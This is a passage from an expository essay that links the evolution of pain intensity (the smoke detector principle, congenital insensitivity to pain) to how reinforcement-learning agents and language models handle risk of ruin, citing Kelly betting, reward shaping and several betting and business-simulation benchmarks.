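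If the extra pain reduces an animal's expected offspring from 4 to 3.999, its disadvantage is 0.025 percent. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a disadvantage is smaller than 1 divided by twice the population size. Dolores's severe pain could therefore persist by chance in a population well below 2,000, while selection would tend to remove it from a much larger one. If only one animal in a hundred ever has such an emergency, the threshold rises to about 200,000. So unnecessarily intense pain is most likely to persist in small populations and in response to rare dangers.

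False alarms make the extra disadvantage of severe pain more important, because an animal in agony over a danger that isn't there neglects everything else without any benefit.

### The smoke detector principle

False alarms are normal in a well-designed defense. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares protective responses such as panic and vomiting to a household smoke detector, which is worth having even though burnt toast sets it off. Suppose that fleeing costs an animal 1 unit and fully protects it from an attack that would cost 1,000. If p is the chance that a noise comes from a predator, staying put has an average cost of 1,000p. Fleeing is better when

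1,000p > 1, or p > 1/1,000

At exactly that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 flights are unnecessary. The calculation uses ordinary averages and treats a loss of 1,000 as 1,000 times as bad as a loss of 1, so it doesn't depend on loss aversion or bet-hedging.

Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives a fuller example, in which noises vary in loudness. Predators make one in ten of the noises, and their noises are on average two standard deviations louder than harmless ones. If an attack is again about 1,000 times as harmful as fleeing, an animal following the best rule flees from 99.96 percent of predators and 91 percent of harmless noises, so 89 percent of its flights are false alarms.

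The principle explains why alarms go off so often, but not why they should feel terrible. The animal in the example could flee in mild unease or in terror and suffer the same harm of 1. If terror did more harm, the difference would add up over many false alarms. Suppose a terrifying alarm does 1.1 units of harm. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the extra 0.1 adds up to 100 over 1,000 alarms, a tenth of the harm from one attack. The argument that such harm doesn't matter when death is near works poorly for fear, because most alarms sound when death isn't near. It works better for Dolores, since the state of the body is a fairly reliable sign of starvation.

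Pain can vary in strength, so there is also the question of how strong it should be. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, states a separate rule for graded defenses such as pain and fever: the response should increase until a further increase would do more harm than it prevents. In one illustration, a defense at level L does 0.05L of harm itself and leaves 1/(L + 0.1) of harm unprevented. Total harm is lowest, at 0.44, when L is about 4.4. It rises to 0.75 if the level is three units too low, but only to 0.50 if the level is three units too high. An animal that can't set the level precisely should therefore aim somewhat too high.

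This is the best argument that the smoke detector principle implies strong pain, and Nesse expects graded responses to be more intense than the situation usually requires. But the model covers how much a defense does, such as how far pain restricts movement, and not how it feels. The best level also rises slowly with the danger. Making the harm 80 times as large makes the best level only about nine times as high, because L + 0.1 grows with the square root of the harm. The square root comes from a curve Nesse chose as an illustration, but the example shows that even if feelings exactly matched the strength of a defense, they needn't be proportional to the stakes. For other defenses, such as fever, the safest setting may be slightly too low, because a fever that goes too high can cause seizures.

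People can usually take painkillers without coming to harm, which is some evidence that pain is often stronger than it needs to be. But Nesse and Schulkin report that patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs for osteoarthritis tend to wear out their joints faster, so some pain that seems excessive is still protective.

### People who can't feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their injuries show how much pain protects the rest of us. FindZebra's *Indifference To Pain, Congenital, Autosomal Recessive* summarizes a 2006 study by Cox and colleagues of several children with the condition. One was a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a house roof. All the children had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and two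 had lost the last third of the tongue. They felt touch, warmth, cold and pressure normally, and their parents and teachers considered their intelligence normal.

Other reports are similar. In *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region*, a boy's family discovered his insensitivity to pain when he was 15 months old, after hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without causing him pain. He later had several painless skull fractures. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* describes ten children from two Paris hospitals, six of them with congenital insensitivity to pain. Their injuries included broken bones and dislocated joints, which in such children typically follow minor accidents and go unnoticed.

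Nearly 20 percent of children with a form of the condition that also prevents sweating died before age three in earlier records, according to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*. Survival has since improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and closer supervision. Some of the earlier deaths probably weren't due to the lack of pain, because children who can't sweat can die from overheating.

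These cases are strong evidence that the pain system as a whole keeps people alive, but weaker evidence that the feeling itself does. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) defines the condition as an absence of nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* identifies one cause as a mutation in *SCN9A*, a gene for a channel that nerve cells need to send signals about painful stimuli. Without a working channel, those signals don't reach the brain. The children lack both the information and the feeling, so we can't tell how they would do with the information but not the feeling.

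Patients who receive the information that pain provides but don't mind the pain would provide a better test. Kozuch describes people with severe chronic pain who had a part of the brain called the anterior cingulate cortex removed. Afterward they said they still felt the pain but it no longer bothered them. The operation shows that people can feel pain without finding it unpleasant. To find out how much the unpleasantness helps prevent injury, researchers would have to follow such patients for years and count their injuries.

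Some protection doesn't require felt pain. People constantly shift their weight slightly, which protects their skin and joints. Nesse and Schulkin attribute this fidgeting to nociception, and mention the view that pain occurs only when these subtler signals have failed to protect the body. Water fleas grow sharp protective helmets if they encounter traces of predators early in life. Desert seeds and bacteria hedge against disaster without a nervous system.

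The children feel no pain at all, so their injuries can't show whether pain at half the usual intensity would protect them as well as pain at full intensity. The injuries show that a person may need the pain Mildred feels to stay alive, but they don't show whether anyone needs the pain Dolores feels.

### Whether graded pleasure could replace pain

If only differences between values matter, an animal might not need pain. Vacchablogga's *The evolution of pain* (2020) imagines a creature that feels strong pleasure while its legs are healthy and mild pleasure when they are broken. If it can compare the two states and wants as much pleasure as possible, it will look after its legs as carefully as we look after ours.

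Simple animals may not be able to compare their present state with a better one. Pain gives an animal an immediate reason to leave its present state, while pleasure gives it a reason to stay. An animal that can't imagine having healthy legs would have no motive to do anything about a broken leg that felt mildly pleasant. Even an animal that can make the comparison would be indifferent to danger if it were satisfied with a certain amount of pleasure and guaranteed to get it.

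Pleasure is also hard to attach to the right thing. Schubert points out that a robot that enjoyed caring for an injured leg would try to get injured. If it enjoyed narrowly avoiding injuries, it would look for danger. If it felt happier the safer it was, it might neglect an accidental injury.

Tomasik adds that it takes less effort to make fire painful than to make everything except fire more pleasant, and suggests that a brain with separate systems for pleasure and pain can leave both nearly silent most of the time. A single system that represented both through its firing rate would need to fire fairly fast even when nothing was happening, to leave room for the rate to drop. This could explain why animals have both kinds of feeling without either being especially intense.

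Punishment has a modest advantage over reward in learning experiments. In early studies, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. One explanation is that an animal that learns one of two options is wrong also learns that the other is right. A study of people sorting things into four categories, where ruling out one category doesn't reveal the right one, found no difference between positive and negative feedback. If that explanation is correct, punishment helped because it was more informative, and less painful punishment would have helped just as much.

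There are fairly good reasons for a simple animal to have some feelings below neutral. Suppose it leaves any state with a negative value and stays in any state with a positive one. Adding 11 to all its values would raise the value of a broken leg from −10 to +1, and the animal would stay where it fell. If we multiplied them by 100 instead, the leg would go from −10 to −1000, and the animal would still get up.

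## How artificial agents that maximize long-run growth treat losses

Biologists have to infer what an animal's behavior maximizes, but the designers of an artificial agent can write down its objective. We can then calculate how careful the agent should be and test whether changing the objective changes its behavior. We assume a single agent that nobody can restore after ruin. Ruin is then a permanent zero, whereas an animal's lineage usually survives the death of one member.

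### The Kelly rule

Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands in its favor 60 percent of the time. It wins as much as it stakes, or loses the stake. If it stakes a fraction q of its money each time, a win multiplies its money by 1 + q and a loss by 1 − q. The average logarithm of its growth factor is

L(q) = 0.6 ln(1 + q) + 0.4 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + q) = 0.4/(1 − q), so the best stake q is 0.2, or 20 percent. For any chance of winning p above one half, the same steps give a best stake of 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule for even-money bets, which John Kelly published in 1956.

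| Stake | Logarithmic growth per bet | Median money after 100 bets, per dollar | Average money after 100 bets, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 0.03 | 13,800 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

The gambler who bet everything every time was playing with this same coin. Over ten bets, that strategy multiplies expected wealth by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, but the chance of having any money left is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

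Tal and Tran cite two results that Leo Breiman proved in 1961. The ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of anyone with an essentially different strategy grows without limit. The Kelly bettor also has the shortest expected time to reach a very large sum.

Even so, the Kelly stake is risky. At 20 percent, the average of 1/wealth stays constant from one bet to the next, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so the agent has a 40 to 50 percent chance of losing at least half its starting money at some point. Staking 10 percent reduces that chance to about one in ten, while growth falls only from 2.0 to 1.5 percent per bet. Many gamblers therefore stake a fraction of the Kelly amount.

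A smaller stake also protects against wrong estimates. Suppose an agent believes its chance of winning is 60 percent and stakes 20 percent of its money. If the true chance is 55 percent, its growth rate is almost zero. If the true chance is 50 percent, its money shrinks by about 2 percent per bet.

### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson accepted this mathematics but denied that everyone should bet to maximize long-run growth. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971), he argued that a strategy can be almost certain to end up ahead and still be wrong for some people, because people differ in how much they value gains and losses of different sizes. He repeated the argument in a 1979 paper.

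Someone who values money by its square root does best to stake 5/13 of their money, or about 38 percent, on each toss of the 60 percent coin. After 100 bets, the average square root of their wealth is 7.1 times its starting value, compared with 4.4 times at the Kelly stake, and the gap widens with more bets. Their median wealth barely grows, but they aren't trying to maximize it. A more cautious person, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, would stake about 10 percent.

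Samuelson seems clearly right that none of these people is irrational. An agent that wants the highest long-run growth rate should follow the Kelly rule, but the rule is not a reason to want that. Levien and colleagues, who derive the rule for bacteria and gamblers, likewise write that the right stake "depends on our objective". Somebody has to choose an artificial agent's objective, and they usually choose something other than long-run growth.

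### The price of ruin in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. This objective does not penalize variation in that sum. If the agent becomes careful, the cause must be how its designers defined the rewards or how its environment affects it.

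*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route yields 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

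The average per trip is misleading because it leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes. A robot that maximizes its total over a fixed number of trips becomes careful without using logarithms. Taking the direct route gains it 9.1 points now but reduces the points it can expect later by 1 percent, so the safe route is better whenever it can expect more than 910 further points. It should take the safe route until it has 11 trips left, then take the direct route through the crowd. An old animal that can expect few more offspring should take more risks for the same reason.

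Designers often discount future rewards, which puts a limit on how much ruin can matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step's reward counts for 1 percent less than the reward of the step before. An agent that earns 1 per step then has a future worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, loses about 100 in discounted reward if it is shut out for good. A 1 percent risk of ruin lowers its expected return by about 1, so it should accept that risk for any bonus larger than 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would lose about 1,000 from the same ruin. The delivery robot should choose the safe route only if its discount factor per trip is above about 0.92. At 0.9, it should always choose the route through the crowd, where it would last 100 trips on average.

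An agent that maximizes logarithmic growth treats total ruin as infinitely bad. This can be a disadvantage, because if every available action carries some risk of ruin, the agent has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a million to a risk of one in two. If it treated ruin as a finite loss, it could choose between them.

### The same caution from opposite rewards

Two agents can be equally careful even if one receives only rewards and the other only penalties. Suppose the first gets +1 for each step it is alive, including the last. The second gets 0 on every step before its last and −99 on its last. Both have a discount factor of 0.99.

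| Steps survived | Total for the first agent | Total for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −99.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | −90.4 |
| 100 | 63.4 | −36.6 |
| Forever | 100 | 0 |

The second total is always 100 lower than the first. A constant difference can't change which option has the higher average, so the same policy is best for both agents, whatever dangers they face.

This is a case of a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state s of the agent and its surroundings a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

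γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole life, the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. In the example, being alive has a potential of 100 and being dead has a potential of 0. Each ordinary step becomes 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, and the last step becomes 1 + 0 − 100 = −99.

If being alive has a potential of 200 instead, the agent gets −1 on every ordinary step and −199 on the last. All its rewards are then negative, but it should still try to live as long as possible. We can also multiply all the rewards by 1,000 without changing the best policy, as with the rescaled values of an injury and a meal. We therefore can't infer the sign or size of the penalty that made an agent cautious from its caution alone.

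The theorem covers the best policy, which a real agent may never find. Engineers use reward shaping because it can make the same task easier to learn. The first agent learns a little from every step, while the second learns nothing about what is dangerous until it first dies in training. Two half-trained agents could therefore behave differently, but only because of how much each had learned.

### Rewards that multiply

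Maximizing the sum of its rewards was enough to make the delivery robot careful, but it isn't enough when each result multiplies the last. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained agents to choose what fraction of their money to stake on Ole Peters's coin toss, where the stake grows 50 percent on heads and shrinks 40 percent on tails. Staking everything gives the highest average return, while staking 25 percent gives the highest long-run growth, about 0.6 percent per toss.

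They used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with its usual settings. In one version the reward was the change in the agent's money, and in the other it was the change in the logarithm of that money. After 100,000 rounds of training, they ran each policy 100 times, with 1,000 tosses per run and 100 units of money at the start.

| Reward during training | Median final money | Mean final money |
|---|---|---|
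| Change in money | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of money | 5,645 | 15,883 |

Both agents played the same game and used the same algorithm, so the difference in their results comes from the choice of reward. The agent trained on plain money had the lower mean over 100 runs, even though it was supposed to maximize the mean, because its enormous wins were too rare to show up. Over a million runs, its mean rose to about 48,000. The logarithmic agent could also have done better, since a steady stake of 25 percent would typically have turned 100 into about 50,000.

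Baumann and colleagues explain in their 2026 review that average-reward learning, which maximizes the average reward per step over an endless run, doesn't solve the problem. It still averages over all possible runs before choosing, and that average favors staking everything. The review also describes three methods that do produce careful agents in this game.

The first method learns a suitable transformation of the rewards from data, so nobody has to know in advance that the logarithm is the right one. The second, from Sheng and Baumann's *Beyond expected value* (2025), adds an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective. For most of the weights they tried, it improved the median score on two standard test tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. Their estimate is the Nth root of the sum of the last N rewards, which reduces the influence of very large rewards,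 but a single zero doesn't make the estimate zero. Rewards of 5 and 0 give √5, or about 2.2, while their geometric mean is 0.

The third method makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training round. Agents trained this way switch from a risky option to a safe one at about the point where the safe one starts to give higher growth. This is slightly surprising, because the risky option still has the better average outcome. The likely reason is that after many multiplications, the huge wins are so rare that the agent almost never sees one in training, so it learns something close to the typical result. If it trained long enough to see those wins at their true frequency, it might start gambling again.

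So far, researchers have tried all three methods only on fairly simple tasks.

### Language models with a bankroll

A language model in a betting test has already been trained for other purposes, and the experimenters can only tell it what to maximize. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models a bankroll and asked it to grow the bankroll as much as possible over the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. The score after each day of matches was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, which is the quantity that the Kelly rule maximizes. Each model played the season five times.

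| Model | Average return | Ruined in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | No |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | Yes |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing, mainly because the models predicted poorly. The Kelly rule makes money only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds, and on average every model's were further away. The bookmakers' margin of about 5 percent also made it harder to profit. A bettor without an advantage should stake as little as possible. GPT-5.4 reached this conclusion in one run and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

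The models also failed to do what they had planned, which shows that telling a model to maximize growth and scoring it on growth isn't enough to make it do so. Nearly all of them discussed Kelly staking, but in seven runs the model wrote code for it and never used the code when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, couldn't get its betting commands to work, and accidentally bet 98 percent of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

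In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people and language models staked part of their points on which type of box held a coin. People staked more as the odds improved. DeepSeek and one of the GPT models staked around 90 percent whatever the odds, Claude always staked more than 60 percent, and another GPT model generally staked less than 50 percent. For an even-money bet, 90 percent is the Kelly stake only when the chance of winning is 95 percent. These models still matched or beat people on total points, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent manages risk well.

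In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six small or older language models play a slot machine that wins 30 percent of the time and pays three times the stake. Each dollar staked returns 90 cents on average, so an agent that maximizes either average wealth or long-run growth should refuse to play. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, and each started with $100. When every bet was $10, they went bankrupt in 0 to 3 percent of games, depending on the model. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 percent.

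In a follow-up with LLaMA-3.1-8B, bankruptcies rose sharply only when the model could change its stake every round. It went bankrupt in 2 percent of games with a fixed $70 stake, 5 percent when it chose one stake of up to $70 and had to keep it, and 85 percent when it could choose again every round. It usually quit after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but kept playing for about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Across the six models, the share of the balance staked rose by an average of 58 percent after a single loss when the models could choose their stakes. A Kelly bettor stakes the same fraction after a loss as before it, so raising that fraction in response to a loss does not maximize long-run growth.

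### Simulated businesses

Running a business is closer to the herders' problem, because the agent has to take some risks to grow and can lose everything by taking too many. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run a software startup for 500 simulated days, three times each. Each run started with $1 million and ended early if cash fell below zero. The score was the cash left at the end.

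| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 |

The other nine models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, two versions of GLM (5.1 and 5.2) and four older or smaller Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7). All nine went bankrupt at least once, and none ended a run with more than about $71,000.

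If we count a bankruptcy as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $3.8 million over its three runs, more than ten times Qwen 3.7 Max's best result. By the geometric mean, GPT-5.6 Sol scores zero and Qwen 3.7 Max scores higher. The benchmark scores models on cash, with no extra penalty for bankruptcy, so by that measure GPT-5.6 Sol did better despite being riskier. Three runs are too few to say how often either model would fail. A high risk of bankruptcy also doesn't guarantee a chance of large gains, since Grok 4.20 went bankrupt every time without ever coming close to a large success.

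Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *E-Commerce Bench*, where 18 models each ran an online store for a simulated year five times, starting each run with ¥100,000. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, about ¥1.43 million on average, followed by Claude Fable 5. Of the 14 models that never went bankrupt, these two kept the smallest average cash reserves. The three models that always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. Large reserves made ruin less likely but slowed growth, as dormant seeds do for a desert plant.

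Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, all of them by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3.5-Plus. A run ended after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, but on 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings across the whole study, the model could have covered the shortfall by transferring money from the store's sales account. The bankruptcies therefore don't show that these four models are risk-seeking. Likewise, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test of this kind, traced most failures to models losing track of their situation, for instance by treating an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived.

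Newer models still have trouble with such tasks. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash each managed 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. Four of the five earned less than a simple restocking rule. An agent's bankruptcies reveal its attitude to risk only if it is competent enough to avoid them, which isn't yet clear for many of these models.

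### What a felt loss would require

None of these results shows that an agent feels its losses. Lee and colleagues say that they make no claim about experience or suffering, and that "addiction-like" describes only a pattern of behavior. They changed how much LLaMA and Gemma wagered by adding a pattern, derived from the models' own betting, to the models' internal activity. This is evidence that an internal state influences how much a model risks, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a thermostat also has an internal state that influences what it does.

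A negative reward is even weaker evidence, because reward shaping can make it positive without changing the best policy. Also, once the coin-toss agent has learned its policy in training, it can choose its stakes without receiving any reward, so the penalty that made it careful needn't be present when it loses.

To say that the agent feels such a loss, we would need a general theory of consciousness that gives us reason to think the agent has experiences. We would also need to find something that happens inside the agent when it loses and that is unpleasant according to the theory. To say how unpleasant it is, we would need a neutral point and a scale that don't depend on the agent's choices, and nobody has these even for Dolores and Mildred.
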